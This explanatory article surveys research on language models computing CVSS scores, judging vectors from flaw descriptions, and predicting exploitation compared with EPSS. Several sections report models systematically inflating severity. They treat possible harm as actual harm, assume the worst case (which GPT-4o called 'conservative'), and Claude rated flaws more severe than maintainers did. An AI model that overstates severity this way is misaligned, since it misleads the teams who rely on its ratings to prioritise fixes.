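Readers can catch a mismatched 9.8 without a calculator, because only one of the 2,592 possible v3.1 vectors has that score. It is the vector NVD gave the SAP flaw. The next most severe vectors with Scope Unchanged score 9.4, and no vector with Scope Changed scores between 9.6 and 9.9. If a v3.1 answer pairs 9.8 with any other vector, the score or the vector is wrong.

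Feng and colleagues don't say how often such errors occurred. Their remedy is to have the model give only the vector and let a program calculate the score, so the model never writes a score that could contradict the vector.

A model can also run the program itself. In a later part of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 had a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, and it calculated every score correctly on four bug reports, which are too few to estimate an error rate. The comparison model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was weaker and had no tools, so the study can't separate the benefit of Python from that of a better model. A chatbot's answer doesn't always show whether it used such a tool, but a separate recalculation shows whether the score matches its vector.

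### Calculation without tools

The clearest test of the arithmetic alone is part of SECURE (2024), in which Bhusal and colleagues asked seven models for the scores of 100 different v3.1 vectors from CISA. The question included the vector, so the models had to know the formula but didn't have to judge anything.

| Model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.81 |
| Gemini-Pro | 1.00 |
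| ChatGPT-3.5 | 1.26 |
| Llama3-70B | 1.54 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.63 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.82 |

A calculator would have an error of zero. The best model's error was almost as large as the fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini's 0.85 points, even though Phi-3.5-mini also had to judge the metrics from a description. The two tests used different flaws, however. An average error of 0.81 could come from many answers that were slightly off or from a few that were far off.

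When the researchers asked for a detailed explanation with each answer, ChatGPT-4's average error fell by 21%, to about 0.64, and Llama3-70B's by 14%, to about 1.32. The explanations took up to 35 times as long to generate, and the remaining errors were still large for a calculation that a simple program does perfectly.

Bhusal and colleagues also ran each question five times. Smaller models generally varied more from run to run, though Mixtral-8x7B was an exception. If a chatbot gives two different scores for the same vector, at least one must be wrong. Getting the same score twice proves less, since a model can repeat a mistake.

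Current models are much better at arithmetic than these, but nobody seems to have published their error rate on this task without tools. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reran three SECURE tasks in 2026 with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but evidently left out the calculation task. The three tasks had 2,502 questions, the same number as SECURE's two multiple-choice tasks and its test of reading CVE records combined.

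Many newer tests use a program to calculate the score from the vector. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), for example, the models read a description and write only a vector, which the researchers then convert into a score. This is a sensible way to test judgement, but it can't show whether a score that a chatbot gives itself, such as "8.8", matches its vector. *Benchmarking LLMs in an Embodied Environment for Blue Team Threat Hunting* (2025) still has a prompt that asks the model to apply the official equations and rounding rules itself and explain each step.

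### Recalculating a v4.0 score

The check also works for CVSS v4.0, but the program needs different rules from the first step. The metrics must appear in a fixed order, whereas v3.1 allows any order. FIRST lists as invalid a vector with its metrics out of order, one without the version prefix, and one with "ui" in lowercase. Version 4.0 has eleven base metrics instead of eight. It drops Scope, and the assessor rates the harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately.

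The calculation starts by finding which of the 270 MacroVectors the vector belongs to. Take an easy network attack with High impact on the vulnerable system and none on any other:

```
CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N
```

Six sets of metrics each give one digit, where 0 is the most severe:

| Set | What it covers | Digit here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack vector, privileges, user interaction | 0 |
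| 2 | Attack complexity and other requirements | 0 |
| 3 | Impact on the vulnerable system | 0 |
| 4 | Impact on other systems | 2 |
| 5 | Whether attackers have exploited the flaw | 0 (worst case, as the vector doesn't say) |
| 6 | Impact combined with the organisation's security needs | 0 (worst case, as the vector doesn't say) |

The v4.0 vector's code is 000200, and its score in FIRST's lookup table is 9.3. The closest v3.1 equivalent scores 9.8, so a model that gives 9.8 for the v4.0 vector may have carried over the older score.

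The table value belongs to the most severe vector in each MacroVector. For milder ones, the program subtracts a small correction:

```
Score = table value − average of (gap × distance / depth)
```

For each set, the gap is the difference in score between this MacroVector and the next one down. The distance is the number of single-step changes between the most severe vector and the one being scored, and the depth is the largest possible distance. If one set has a gap of 0.8, a distance of 2 and a depth of 4, it contributes 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.4. If three other sets contribute 0, the average is 0.1, and the program subtracts 0.1 from the table value.

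Sets with no lower MacroVector don't count towards the average, which is why the example keeps its full 9.3 even though its impact on other systems is the lowest possible. Sets 3 and 6 overlap, so the program has to treat them as one. It rounds the final score to the nearest tenth, instead of always up as in v3.1.

To score a v4.0 vector, a model without tools would need to have memorized the right entry in a table of 270 scores, and it can't derive a missing entry from the others. Errors may therefore be more common in v4.0 than in v3.1, but this is untested. Dixit and colleagues left v4.0 out of their study, though they expect recalculation to work there too.

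Using an existing program is safer than writing one from a summary of the method. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), for example, describes the correction as an average over all six sets, without mentioning that two of them must be combined. Its researchers did check their scores against FIRST's official test vectors and Red Hat's Python library, which is the right precaution for anyone writing their own calculator. Debian's *cvss4.py* is a Python version based on Red Hat's JavaScript code, with the lookup table included. CERT/CC offers a simpler tool that converts the MacroVector directly to a severity level, so it can check a rating such as "Critical" but not a numerical score such as 9.3.

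## Scores a model judges from a description

Recalculating a score can't show whether its vector is right. When nobody has published a score for a flaw, the model has to choose the eight values from a description of the flaw. The SAP description doesn't settle the Availability value, and many descriptions contain even less detail.

Researchers test how well models score a vulnerability from its description by withholding the published vector and then comparing it with the model's. An answer counts as correct if it matches the vector from NVD or the vendor, so these studies measure agreement with an official assessor, who can also be wrong.

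### The main studies

CTIBench, a set of cybersecurity tests from 2024, has 1,000 CVE descriptions for which a model must write a v3.1 vector. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* shows how five models of that time answered. One description mentions an "out of bounds write" that could cause "local denial of service with System execution privileges needed", with no user interaction required. These details almost determine the vector, yet three of the five models got it wrong. GPT-3.5 rated Integrity High instead of Availability, and two Llama 3 models rated both High. GPT-3.5's vector still gives the right score, 4.4, because the formula weights the two impacts equally, but the Llama vectors give 6.0.

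Later studies used more flaws or newer models. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah and colleagues) tested six models on more than 31,000 descriptions. *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?* (Marchiori, Donadel and Conti, 2025) tested seven models, most of them small, on CVE records from March 2025 onward, to keep the answers out of the models' training data. *AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with classifiers, which are smaller models trained only to pick metric values. The most recent study, *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, used reports from bug trackers, mailing lists and similar sources. These reports appeared on average 38 days before NVD's score.

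| Study | Text | Best prompted model | Its result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafarikhah and colleagues | 31,000 CVE descriptions | GPT-5 | 79.0% of metrics correct | 57.4% for always giving the most common value |
| Marchiori and colleagues | 1,000 CVE descriptions | Gemma 3 | 73.8% of metrics correct | 81.1% for a classifier |
| Sanvito and colleagues, no examples in the prompt | About 5,500 CVE descriptions | o3-mini | 84.6% of metrics correct; mean error 1.20 points | 59.5% and 2.84 points for always giving the worst value |
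| Sanvito and colleagues, 24 examples in the prompt | The same descriptions | GPT-4o | 91.5% of metrics correct; mean error 0.61 points | 92.9% and 0.55 points for a classifier |
| *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* | 851 early reports | GPT-4o mini | Mean error 1.31 points | 0.72 points for the paper's own system |

The table shows that a classifier trained on scored flaws can beat a much larger model that only gets a prompt. It doesn't rank the models, because the texts, years and reference scores differ. Talibzade, Drago and Bergadano (2025), in *On Using LLMs for Vulnerability Classification*, found that even classifiers that rely on word frequencies can beat much larger prompted models. They suggest that CVE descriptions are so formulaic that a few keywords reveal the main features of a flaw.

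Some of these comparisons favour the classifiers, though. Marchiori and colleagues tested the language models on the newest 1,000 records but the classifiers on a fifth of a collection going back to 2002. Sanvito and colleagues split their records at random, so a test flaw could have a near-copy among the training records. Near-copies also help a prompted model: GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 91.5% when a program added the 24 most similar scored descriptions to each prompt, but a new kind of flaw has no near-copies to add. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini from the previous section had a mean error of 0.85 points when tested on a later year's flaws.

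Memory can also distort the results if the prompt includes the CVE number, because the test then measures recall as well as judgement. When Jafarikhah and colleagues added the CVE number to the prompt for 1,000 flaws from 2024, accuracy rose sharply, which they attribute to models recalling published vectors. Adding the product names and the type of weakness made little difference.

Official descriptions are also easier to score than raw reports, because someone has already worked out what the flaw does. In *Towards Early Warning*, a classifier trained on NVD descriptions had a mean error of 0.89 points on similar descriptions and 1.31 on early reports. Someone who pastes a fresh bug report into a chatbot should expect larger errors than those found in studies of CVE descriptions.

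### Why accuracy per metric misleads

GPT-5's average of 79% hides large differences between the eight metrics. In the results from Jafarikhah and colleagues, the baseline is the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common value:

| Metric | Baseline | GPT-5 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 0.8 |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 8.8 |
| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 15.3 |
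| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 22.1 |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 25.7 |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 28.3 |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 30.7 |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 40.8 |

On Attack Complexity, GPT-5 barely beat a program that always answers "Low", and the other five models did worse than that program. An accuracy of 80% on this metric is therefore no evidence that a model has understood the flaw. GPT-5's two weakest metrics were Privileges Required and Availability. These were also hard for the smaller models tested by Marchiori and colleagues, none of which got more than 48% right on either metric.

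A vector is reliable only if all eight of its values are right. On a sample of 2,000 flaws, the fine-tuned model in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* averaged 87.5% accuracy per metric, and 48.0% of its vectors were fully correct. If each value had an independent 87.5% chance of being right, only about 34% of vectors would be fully correct (0.875 to the eighth power), so the model's errors must cluster, with several in some vectors and none in others. On the full test set, 25.5% of the vectors had one wrong value, 12.7% had two and 13.0% had three or more.

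If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would produce a fully correct vector only about 15% of the time. The real share is probably higher, since its errors are likely to cluster too, but Jafarikhah and colleagues don't report it.

One wrong value can be enough to change the severity level. CVE-2024-0003, the storage-system flaw from the previous section, lets "a malicious user" create a privileged account through "a remote administrative service". NIST seems to have taken "administrative" to mean that the attacker needs high privileges. The fine-tuned model chose None instead, perhaps because of "malicious user". The other seven values matched:

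| Privileges Required | Exploitability | Base score | Severity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model) | 3.9 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Low | 2.8 | 8.8 | High |
| High (NVD) | 1.2 | 7.2 | High |

When the fine-tuned model got exactly one value in the vector wrong, that value was Privileges Required in 38% of cases and Availability in 17%. Privileges Required is therefore the best metric to check if there is time for only one.

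A model can also get more metrics right than another and still produce worse scores. Sanvito and colleagues tested models on CVSS v4.0 using 38 examples that FIRST had scored. In its most accurate setup, o3-mini got 78.0% of the metrics right but had a mean error of 2.10 points, almost as large as the 2.31-point error from always choosing the worst value. DeepSeek-R1 got 73.9% of the metrics right, with a mean error of 1.18 points. Anyone choosing a model for this task should compare errors in the final score, along with the share of fully correct vectors.

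### A bias towards high scores

In most studies that report a direction, models score flaws too high more often than too low, so the errors don't fully cancel out across a team's whole list of flaws. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini scored 20.0% of the flaws in its test at 9.8, compared with 10.5% in NVD. It rated 7,568 flaws Critical, compared with 4,800 in NVD, and fewer than half of its Critical ratings matched NVD's. It gave a Low rating to only 11.4% of the flaws that NVD rates Low.

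This is partly because the model rarely chose uncommon values, several of which are milder. NVD rated Attack Complexity High for 5.7% of the flaws, but the model did so for only 1.8%. NVD rated Availability Low for 9.0%, and the model did so for 0.2%. SAP rated Availability Low for its own flaw, so this model would almost never have agreed with SAP's rating.

The model also seems to have learned which types of weakness usually get high scores. CVE-2024-0257 is a buffer overflow in the robotics program RoboDK that "may crash the application". NVD gave it 3.3 because a crash affects only availability. The model gave it 7.8 and rated all three impacts High, as if an attacker could take over the program.

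Short descriptions make this worse because they give the model little besides the weakness type. The model chose the right severity level for 61.7% of the shortest quarter of descriptions and about 74% of the longest half, but Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong link between length and accuracy. Longer descriptions don't always contain more useful detail, and both results could hold if extra words help only up to a point, because a simple correlation can miss such a pattern.

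### Severity scores for bug-bounty reports

Bug-bounty programmes pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, typically more for severe ones. The reports are longer than CVE descriptions and include the researcher's own account of the possible damage. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 such reports from Huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI software. They used the scores that the vendor and the researcher had agreed on as the reference. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, LLaMA-3.1-405B and smaller ones that a company can run itself.

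Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o with step-by-step instructions and LLaMA-3.1-405B with the same instructions and an example did best, each giving the correct severity level for 49.58% of the reports. Always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.17%, and a classifier based on word frequencies reached 42.92%. With 240 reports, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the lead over the classifier is small. Fine-tuning raised one small model to 56.25%, but the researchers chose its settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is too optimistic.

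Feng and colleagues tried up to four kinds of prompt with each model, for 30 combinations in all:

| Share of reports | Lowest of the 30 | Highest of the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high | 45.4% | 91.0% |
| Score too low | 7.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong severity level | 50.4% | 76.9% |
| Wrong by two or more levels | 5.0% | 41.6% |
| Wrong by more than three points | 14.6% | 42.5% |

All 30 combinations scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and most overestimated severity overall. But the combination that scored 47.9% of the reports too low can have scored at most 52.1% of them too high, so its errors were nearly balanced.

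When the prompt included an example, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 Low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: a high score needs only one plausible way to do serious harm, but a low score requires the model to conclude that no worse attack exists, and reports rarely contain evidence of that.

### Three causes of inflated scores

Feng and colleagues compared the models' reasons with the reference vectors on four reports to find out why scores were too high, and identified three patterns.

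Models score possible harm as actual harm. One report described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files. Its impact section gave planting login keys or a remote-control program as examples of what an attacker could do. The reference vector lists Confidentiality as None because the flaw itself discloses no data, but every usable model rating was High. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was that overwriting files leads to running code, which leads to reading data.

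Models also mistake a large impact for a change in Scope. The CVSS v3.0 documents give the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. Scope stays Unchanged because Word and the files fall under the same security authority, but all eight models answered Changed. For a typical malicious document that gives an attacker full control once the victim opens it, this error raises the v3.1 score from 7.8 to 8.6. A newer model answered correctly, but it may have memorized the example, which appears word for word in the specification.

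When a report leaves out facts, models score it for the worst case. A report about a software library, for example, may omit whether an attacker can reach the faulty function over a network, because that depends on the programs that use the library. Models' answers often noted that a report was incomplete but still gave it a higher severity. GPT-4o's answers described this as conservative.

Four reports can show that these habits exist but not how common they are. Three were chosen at random, and the fourth was the only report in the set with a severity of None. The bias in the full test is consistent with the explanation, but also with others, such as a preference for common values.

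Whether assuming the worst is an error depends on the rules an organisation follows. Feng and colleagues argue that CVSS treats missing information as unknown, but NVD's policy is to assume the worst. For one of the four reports, NVD assumed a network attack that the report didn't establish. A model that does the same may disagree with the vendor and agree with NVD. The other two habits are harder to defend because they conflict with the metrics' definitions.

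### Claude's severity ratings in 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now old. More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's use of Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search widely used software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, Claude rates each flaw when it first analyses it, before any outside review. This differs from scoring a CVE description, because Claude finds the flaw itself and can examine the code.

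The security company VulnCheck compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% High or Critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. So Claude rated at least 40% of these findings High or Critical when the maintainers rated them lower. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers a smaller set of 27 findings. Severity ratings were mismatched for 14 of them, and Claude's was too high in 13 of those. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a split that lopsided towards high ratings would occur less than once in 1,000 tries.

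Maintainers have a reason to rate flaws as less severe, since a severe flaw brings them urgent work and bad publicity. But according to VulnCheck, Anthropic has also acknowledged that Claude rated flaws too highly compared with outside assessors. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about severity. Its public list of findings leaves out the CVSS vectors, so outsiders can't tell which judgements caused the difference in scores.

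Anthropic (2026) also reports that external security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Claude's findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% as valid. This figure looks much better than the previous one, but it measures only whether the flaws were real. A model can be very good at finding real flaws and still exaggerate how serious they are.

### How much human assessors disagree

In the models' defense, people don't agree on CVSS scores either. The best evidence is *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), which asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. The users disagreed about the Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope metrics even for common flaws such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. The researchers found that errors had more to do with the metrics themselves than with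 the assessor's experience.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one flaw. The share of ratings that changed could be lower. If every rating had the same independent chance of changing, a chance of about one in four would produce the 68%.

People also disagree with NVD. Wunder and colleagues cite a study of CVSS v2 by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of ratings from 384 participants had a different severity level from NVD's. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini differed from NVD on about 30% of flaws. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the model was trained on NVD's ratings and v2 has fewer severity levels than v3.1.

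Official scores conflict as well. VulnCheck examined almost 25,000 flaws that both NIST and a vendor had scored, and found conflicting scores for about 56%. Some of these conflicts may be as small as the 0.4-point difference between NVD and SAP, and others are probably mistakes. VulnCheck checked whether User Interaction was set correctly for cross-site scripting and a related attack. It found errors in 1.1% of scores from the primary source, usually NIST, and 15.0% of scores from the secondary source.

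These studies weaken the claim that a model is wrong whenever it differs from NVD. They also mean that no model can fully agree with every official source. In a later test, Feng and colleagues kept their three randomly chosen reports and replaced the None-severity one with a report about a missing password check. Huntr's score differed from NVD's for three of the four reports. The password report scored 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 on NVD.

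Human disagreement doesn't fully explain the models' errors, though. Ordinary differences of opinion would produce errors in both directions, but most of the models tested lean towards higher scores. Scope: Changed is also wrong for the Word flaw regardless of any disagreement, because the specification gives the answer. The studies can't show how much of the 50% error rate on bug-bounty reports comes from the models' mistakes. Measuring that would require several experts to score the same reports independently, and Feng and colleagues know of no test set that includes such scores.

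### Asking for evidence for each metric

A bare vector shows what a model chose but not why, so the model should also quote the words that support each value. The system in *Towards Early Warning* does something similar for the first four metrics. It numbers the sentences in a report, and a language model has to cite the sentences that support each value and give a confidence figure and a short reason. A program then checks that the sentence numbers are valid.

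The system's mean error of 0.72 points isn't evidence for the citations alone. It also removes irrelevant sentences before scoring and uses trained classifiers for Scope and the three impacts. The practical benefit of a citation is that a person can check it in seconds. For CVE-2024-0003, the evidence might look like this:

| Metric | Words in the description | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | "remote" | Network |
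| Attack Complexity | None | Low, by assumption |
| Privileges Required | "malicious user"; "administrative service" | Unclear |
| User Interaction | None | None, by assumption |
| Scope | None | Unchanged, by assumption |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | "privileged access" | High |

A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the text, but it can't easily check whether the words support the value. One useful rule is to flag an impact rating that rests only on a phrase such as "could lead to". Feng and colleagues suggest automating this test, though they haven't tried it.

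Quotations help less when a value depends on something being absent. In CVE-2024-0008, web sessions in a firewall's management page don't expire when they should. The description mentions no user action, so the fine-tuned model chose User Interaction: None and gave a score of 9.8. NVD decided that the attack needs a user and gave 8.8. The model should mark such values as assumptions, as in the table, so that readers know they have no direct support.

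Visible evidence can also make people too trusting. *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) tested a tool that highlights keywords for people scoring a flaw. Among 389 participants recruited online, the tool helped with some metrics, including Privileges Required and Scope, but didn't consistently improve accuracy. Yet it could make people more confident, so the reviewer should choose a value from the quotation before looking at the model's choice.

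### Letting the model answer "undetermined"

A prompt that demands a value for every metric forces a model to guess. Sanvito and colleagues therefore let models answer "don't know". With 24 examples in the prompt, GPT-4o used this option for about 1% of its answers, and Llama 3 never used it. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's "don't know" answers with the worst value, 55% of the replacements matched NVD's values.

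Newer models seem more willing to mark a metric as undetermined. In their later test, Feng and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 this option on the second set of four reports. Both models used it for Attack Vector and Privileges Required on all three reports about software libraries, which lacked this information. The difference might come from the prompts or the longer texts as well as from the models.

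A model can also mark too many metrics as undetermined, which leaves the flaw mostly unscored. After the researchers rearranged the reports into separate fields, Haiku's count of undetermined metrics rose from 10 to 26, out of a possible 32.

When a metric is undetermined, a program can calculate the score for each possible value and show the range. For CVE-2024-0003, with Privileges Required undetermined, the range is 7.2 to 9.8. That includes both High and Critical scores, so somebody should find out what access the attacker needs. For the SAP flaw, Availability could be Low or High, which gives a score of 9.4 or 9.8. Both are Critical, so the difference probably won't affect when anyone installs the patch.

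If nobody can find the missing fact, a fixed rule is better than a new guess each time. In its best estimates, Opus inconsistently assumed a network attack for one library report and a local attack for another. An organisation could have its tools assume a network attack on library code unless the report rules it out. The scores might still be too high, but the error would be consistent.

### Separating observed effects from claimed effects

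The habit of reading possible harm as actual harm starts with reports that mix the two. Feng and colleagues tried rearranging reports into separate fields before a model scored them:

- the faulty component and the security authority it runs under
- how an attacker reaches the flaw, and who controls the input
- what must be true beforehand, such as a login or an action by the victim
- the capability that the attacker gains
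- the effect that the researcher's demonstration actually had
- further consequences that the researcher claims, quoted but not scored
- facts that the report doesn't establish, listed for each metric
- a summary of the evidence without any attack code

In the report about the missing password check, users could change their account's e-mail address without entering a password. Given the original text, Opus reasoned that an attacker could change the address, reset the password and take over the account. The researcher had never claimed this. Opus rated Confidentiality and Integrity High, for a score of 6.1. Given the separate fields, it rated both Low, for a score of 4.2, which is closer to NVD's 3.5 but further from Huntr's 8.1.

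The wording of the fields also affects the score. An earlier version, which stated outright that the researcher hadn't claimed an account takeover, got a lower score of 2.4. So whoever fills in the fields can raise or lower the score, even by accident. A model filled them in for this test, but if researchers did it themselves, those hoping for a larger payment would have a reason to exaggerate the attacker's capability.

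Scoring only the observed effect would also be a mistake. Researchers often use something harmless, such as a ten-second delay or an empty file, to prove that they can run commands on a system. An attacker with the same access could do far more. Both Claude models handled this correctly for two reports, because the fields listed the capability separately from the demonstration. But Haiku gave the file-overwriting flaw only 4.0 after scoring little more than the file created in the demonstration. According to the fields for that flaw, an attacker could control file contents only under certain conditions, and the demonstration hadn't overwritten anything.

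Four reports are too few to show whether separate fields make scores more accurate overall, and the scores looked less accurate with separate fields when compared with Huntr's. The clearer benefit of separate fields is that a reviewer can trace a change in the score to a particular field. Feng and colleagues recommend sending a High or Critical rating to a person if it depends on a chain of further attacks, a changed Scope or missing information. The person may need to ask the vendor or read the code, because reorganizing the report can't add missing facts.

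## Estimates of how likely a flaw is to be exploited

Even a bug report with everything an assessor needs for a CVSS base score can't contain the probability that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days, because that depends on what they do after the report is written. A language model that puts the chance of exploitation at 40% has copied a published forecast, reproduced an old one from its training data, or guessed.

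### A number that changes with the attackers

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, used archived data to reconstruct the scores of CVE-2025-68613, published on 19 December 2025. Its EPSS probability was 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 at 30 days. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog in March 2026. If a model had memorised the first value and repeated it at 30 days, its answer would have been too low by a factor of 18.

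Most changes are smaller, but they are common. *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026) compared 111,114 pairs of successive snapshots of the same flaw, taken at least a week apart, and found that the EPSS probability differed in 60.9% of them. For flaws that entered the KEV catalog, the median gap between publication and listing was 639 days. Attacks can start well before CISA lists a flaw, but a gap that long suggests that a description written on the first day can reveal little about whether the flaw will be exploited.

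A model can't derive the probability from a CVSS score either. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a study by Tan and colleagues that found no clear correlation between CVSS severity and EPSS probability. Martinuz and Ceravolo took flaws from most of 2025 and listed the top 5% by each score. Only 268 of the 1,919 flaws on one list were also on the other.

### What EPSS uses and what its value means

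According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the inputs to EPSS include the vendor, the flaw's age, keywords in the description, the CVSS metrics, online mentions and public exploit code. EPSS learns how these inputs relate to records of real attacks collected by decoy servers, network sensors and other sources. Version 4 added malware activity and detections on individual computers. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 different flaws every month. None of this attack data appears in a CVE record.

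EPSS counts attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed, according to FIRST's explanation of the model (copy hosted by ThreatCluster). The probability covers attacks seen anywhere by the organisations that supply the data, not attacks on one company. An invented probability is hard to disprove by waiting to see what happens, because the outcome for a single flaw can't show whether its value was right. The SAP flaw's 0.157, for example, is compatible with both an attack and a month without one.

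An invented EPSS severity level is easy to spot because EPSS has no severity levels and no official thresholds. An answer that says "EPSS rates this flaw Critical" is wrong whatever the flaw's probability of exploitation.

Version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security reports that version 5 ranks flaws better, detects published exploit code more reliably and gives probabilities closer to the observed rate of exploitation. Version 5 scored 0.633 on the company's accuracy measure and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. The 23% improvement the company reports is the relative increase in this score, and doesn't mean that version 5 finds 23% more of the exploited flaws.

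The switch also changed individual values. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows the flaw's estimated probability of exploitation rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on 15 June. The date suggests the new model, rather than a sudden interest among attackers, caused the jump.

### Effort, coverage and efficiency

Three percentages describe how well a score helps a team choose which flaws to fix. Effort is the share of all flaws that the team selects. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the team selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

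FIRST's example uses 139,473 flaws with v3 scores in October 2023. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them in the following 30 days.

| Rule | Flaws selected | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7.0 or more | 80,024 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS probability of 0.1 or more | 3,735 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule misses more of the exploited flaws but requires less than a twentieth of the work. Coverage means little unless the effort is known, because a team that fixes every flaw reaches 100% coverage.

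### Language models against EPSS

The most direct comparison is Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task*, from 2025. The company's program fetched data about each flaw from a public database, put it into the prompt and asked a model for the probability of exploitation within 30 days. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 each scored 50,000 flaws, sampled to include a range of EPSS values and both exploited and unexploited flaws.

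| Method | Coverage at 10% effort |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | About 20% |
| Claude 3.7 | About 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 | About 35% |
| EPSS | 80% |
| Empirical Security's Global Model | 95% |

Picking flaws at random would cover about 10%, so the language models had some useful information. Their efficiency stayed below 70% at every level of coverage and dropped sharply once coverage passed about 15%. The company suspects that the models did well only while they could find public information about known exploitation.

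The models' probabilities tended to be too high, though all three models also underestimated many flaws. The probabilities also clustered on a few values, which makes them hard to use for ranking. If a model gives 5,000 flaws the same 0.7 and a team can fix only 1,000, the team can't use those scores to choose which 1,000. CVSS scores have the same problem. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's CVSS list for 2025, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 places, while only seven flaws tied at the cutoff of the EPSS list.

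Empirical Security has a commercial interest in the result. Its team helped create EPSS, and it sells the Global Model, which ranked first. The attack data used to judge the answers probably came from the same sources used to train EPSS, which would give EPSS an advantage. But the company published its program and all the scores, so others can check the work.

The company's cost argument is weaker. Scoring the sample cost $2,400, and the company calculates from this that scoring 250,000 flaws would cost $288,000 a day. That assumes hourly updates, but the public EPSS scores change only once a day. Daily updates would cost $12,000 a day, and less if a team rescored only the flaws with new information. That is still a lot to pay for forecasts that are worse than the free ones from EPSS.

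The test also compares sources of information as much as models, because EPSS uses attack data that the language models never saw. It is a fair test of how the models do when someone pastes a CVE record into a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how well they would do with the same data as EPSS.

In *ThreatLens*, Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues trained several models to pick out flaws that would enter the KEV catalog within 30 days, using EPSS values, advisories, public exploits and other evidence available at the time. A text model fine-tuned on this evidence placed 75.6% of the future entries in its weekly top 20, compared with 24.7% for EPSS alone and 80.0% for a simple logistic regression, which did best. The flaws ranked each week included only a sample of those that stayed out of the catalog, so all three figures would be lower in practice. The study suggests that time-stamped evidence and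 training matter more than model size.

The three language models in the benchmark are now outdated, and apparently no one has published a repeat with current ones. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and called language models "competitive but not decisive" against EPSS in predicting exploitation. This is more favorable than Empirical Security's conclusion, but the review relied on the studies' own figures and found that few of them checked whether the probabilities were calibrated.

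### What EPSS misses

The 80% coverage figure for EPSS comes from a company that helps run it. Martinuz and Ceravolo, of the University of Milan, tested version 4 on a harder task. They ranked flaws 30 days after publication, removed those already in the KEV catalog and counted how many of the flaws added later were in the top 5%. Of the 40 flaws from 2025 that CISA added within the next 180 days, 16 were in the top 5% by EPSS and 5 were in the top 5% by CVSS. Of the 11 from the first quarter of 2026, EPSS had 3 in its top 5% and CVSS had 4, but breaking ties differently could have reversed that order.

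These results are consistent with the 80% figure, because EPSS predicts exploitation attempts over 30 days and the KEV catalog covers far fewer flaws. But they show that a low EPSS value doesn't guarantee safety. Of the 40 flaws from 2025, 21 were on neither list.

### Asking whether attackers already exploit a flaw

SSVC, the decision scheme that CISA applied to the SAP flaw, uses the current state of exploitation rather than a forecast. Its four questions are whether attackers are exploiting the flaw or a working attack is public, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much technical damage it does, and how it would affect an organisation's mission and people's wellbeing. A decision tree turns the answers into one of four actions, which run from Track (keep watching) through Track* and Attend to Act (fix it immediately).

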